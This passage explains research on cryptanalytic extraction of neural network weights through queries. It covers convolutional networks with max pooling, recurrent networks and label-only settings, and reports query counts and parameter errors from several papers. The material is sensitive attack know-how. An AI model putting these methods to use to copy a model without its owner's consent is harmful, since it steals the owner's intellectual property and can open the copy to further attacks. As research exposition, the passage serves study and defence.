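A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position of an image. Each position has a neuron that receives only a small patch of the image, and all the neurons share one set of weights and one bias. A 5-by-5 kernel on a 32-by-32 image gives 784 neurons with only 26 parameters, while a fully connected layer of that size would have about 800,000 weights. Sharing makes the attacker's task much smaller, because one complete signature gives the kernel for every position, though an attacker could also treat the layer as a fully connected one with many zero weights.

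Networks often follow a convolution with pooling, which reduces each small block of neurons to a single number. Average pooling is linear, so it adds no creases and the 2020 method applies directly. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each block. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains two difficulties this causes.

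Max pooling hides many ordinary creases. A neuron outputs zero at its critical point, so if any other neuron in the block is active, the crease doesn't affect the maximum. If the four neurons of a 2-by-2 block were each active half the time, independently, only one critical point in eight would remain visible.

New creases also appear where two active neurons tie for the maximum. Neither neuron's sum is zero there. The gradient changes by a multiple of the difference between their rows, and the rows are shifted copies of the same kernel. Take a one-dimensional kernel (2, 5) and three inputs. The two neurons have the rows (2, 5, 0) and (0, 2, 5), and where they tie, the gradient changes by a multiple of

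(2, 5, 0) − (0, 2, 5) = (2, 3, −5).

Only the first neuron receives the first input, and only the second receives the last, so the outer entries give the ratio of the kernel's weights, 2 to 5. The middle entry, 5 − 2, confirms this ratio. The bias can't be recovered from a tie because both neurons share it and it cancels.

To find the bias, the attacker needs a visible ReLU crease, which also determines the kernel's sign. The crease is visible only if the other neurons in the block are inactive. Suppose the true bias is −10 and the attacker finds such a crease at (0, 2, 0), where the first neuron's sum is zero. If the attacker's kernel is (1, 2.5), the bias must be −5 and the second neuron's sum is 2 − 5 = −3, so that neuron is inactive, as required. If the kernel is (−1, −2.5), the bias must be 5 and the second neuron's sum would be 3. That neuron would then be active and hide the crease,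 so this sign is wrong.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, ties were far more common than visible ReLU creases and gave more accurate signatures with fewer queries. Their attack therefore uses ties to recover the kernel and needs as few as one ReLU crease to recover the bias. The largest networks they attacked were versions of LeNet-5, a 1998 digit classifier with two convolutional layers.

| Target | Training data | Recovered | Queries | Largest parameter error |
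|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional layers, one kernel each | MNIST | convolutional layers | 120,000 | 4·10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 convolutional layers, 3 and 4 output channels | CIFAR-10 | convolutional layers | 340,000 | 1·10⁻¹¹ |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | convolutional layers | 160 million | 6·10⁻⁹ |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | convolutional layers and 93% of the next layer's weights | 170 million | 1.5·10⁻⁸ |
| LeNet-5 with one fully connected hidden layer of 20 neurons | MNIST | whole network | 210 million | 7·10⁻⁹ |

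The convolutional layers of LeNet-5 hold about 2,600 of its 62,000 parameters. Most of the rest are in the first fully connected layer, where the attack missed some weights because certain neurons never switched. The reduced version, which the attack recovered completely, has about 11,000 parameters.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, reached deeper convolutional layers by sorting critical points by the image patch that affects them. Neurons in later layers depend on larger patches, so the patch that affects a crease helps identify the layer it comes from. The researchers tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network in the style of VGG, a family of image classifiers.

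The same patterns can reveal an architecture that the attacker doesn't know. In the one-dimensional example, an ordinary crease gives a vector with two adjacent nonzero entries and zeros elsewhere, which shows that the kernel has length 2. The vector for a fully connected neuron would normally have no zeros. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, extended this reasoning to strides, padding, channels and pooling. They identified the architecture of every network they tested, with few extra queries.

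Recurrent networks also share weights, but across time steps. Wei and colleagues chose input sequences that make the network equivalent to an ordinary layered network whose depth doesn't grow with the sequence's length. They then had to match the order and scale of the neurons between steps, because the recovered weights must work at every step.

### When the answer is only a label

Converting raw outputs to probabilities gives little protection. The usual conversion, softmax, makes each probability proportional to e raised to the corresponding output, so log(p₁/p₂) = f₁ − f₂. The difference between two outputs of a network is also a network of the same kind. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* reports successful extractions from the few highest probabilities, and the number of probabilities returned made no significant difference.

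If the owner returns only the predicted label, the attacker can still trace the border between two classes. Suppose the original two-neuron example, with plain ReLUs, answers "yes" when f is above 10 and "no" otherwise. The border, f = 10, has three straight pieces,

6x₁ + 8x₂ = 19, 9x₁ + 2x₂ = 16 and 3x₁ − 6x₂ = 6.

They join at (1.5, 1.25), on the second neuron's boundary, and at (1.8, −0.1), on the first neuron's. The border bends at these points for the same reason a deeper neuron's boundary does. The attacker finds a first border point by repeatedly halving a segment between an input that gets a "yes" and one that gets a "no", then follows the border to a bend.

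Labels show only the direction of each piece of the border, so the attacker can't subtract the gradients on the two sides of a bend. With three or more inputs, the attacker can use the direction of the bend instead, because the bend lies within the neuron's boundary. With three inputs, the border is a surface and each bend is a line. If a first-layer neuron bends the border along (2, 1, 0) in one place and along (0, 1, 1) in another, its row must be perpendicular to both, which gives the signature (1, −2, 2). For deeper layers, the attacker first uses the recovered layers to compute how these directions change the target layer's inputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method and applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers.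 The previous label-only attack had handled no more than four neurons.

That experiment was a proof of concept, not a full extraction from labels. The software had access to the target's internals, and its running time excluded the step of deciding which bends belong to the same neuron. Carlini and colleagues expected a simple version of that step to take weeks for a million bends. Chen, Tang and colleagues (*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, 2026) extrapolated from a small sample that it would take about 94 years for just 100,000 bends in the first layer. Their faster comparison recovered that layer in 6.4 hours, though they still used the target's gradients to find the bends.

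*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* challenges the claim that extraction is polynomial, which relies on the assumption that bends are reasonably easy to find for every neuron. A neuron that is active at every input causes no bend, but the attacker can't leave it out, as they could an always-inactive neuron, because it affects every later layer. In deeper layers, some neurons switch so rarely that finding a bend takes exponentially many queries. The paper proposes cross-layer extraction, which treats such a neuron as permanently active. The neuron then contributes only a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, which the attacker recovers from the bends of neurons in the next layer. The copy is wrong only on the rare inputs where the neuron is inactive.

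In September 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* combined this remedy with a way to find signs that takes no extra queries, and completed the first extractions of trained deep networks from labels alone. The sign method compares the two sides of each bend. On the active side, the border's direction includes the neuron's own contribution, so its angle to the neuron's row varies more from bend to bend than on the inactive side. With 50 bends per neuron, the method found 506 of 510 signs correctly in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. The networks extracted in full were smaller, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and were trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The copies gave the same label as their targets on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Their raw outputs may still differ, because multiplying all outputs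 by the same positive number doesn't change the label.

The weights of convolutional networks can also be recovered from labels. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* that their copies of networks with average pooling matched every tested prediction on variants of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The faster comparison by Chen and colleagues also works with max pooling, where it can combine bends from different positions because they all depend on the same kernel. It recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 from labels in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries, 13 times as many as the attack on raw outputs. The largest parameter error was about 10⁻¹¹, smaller than in the raw-output attack.
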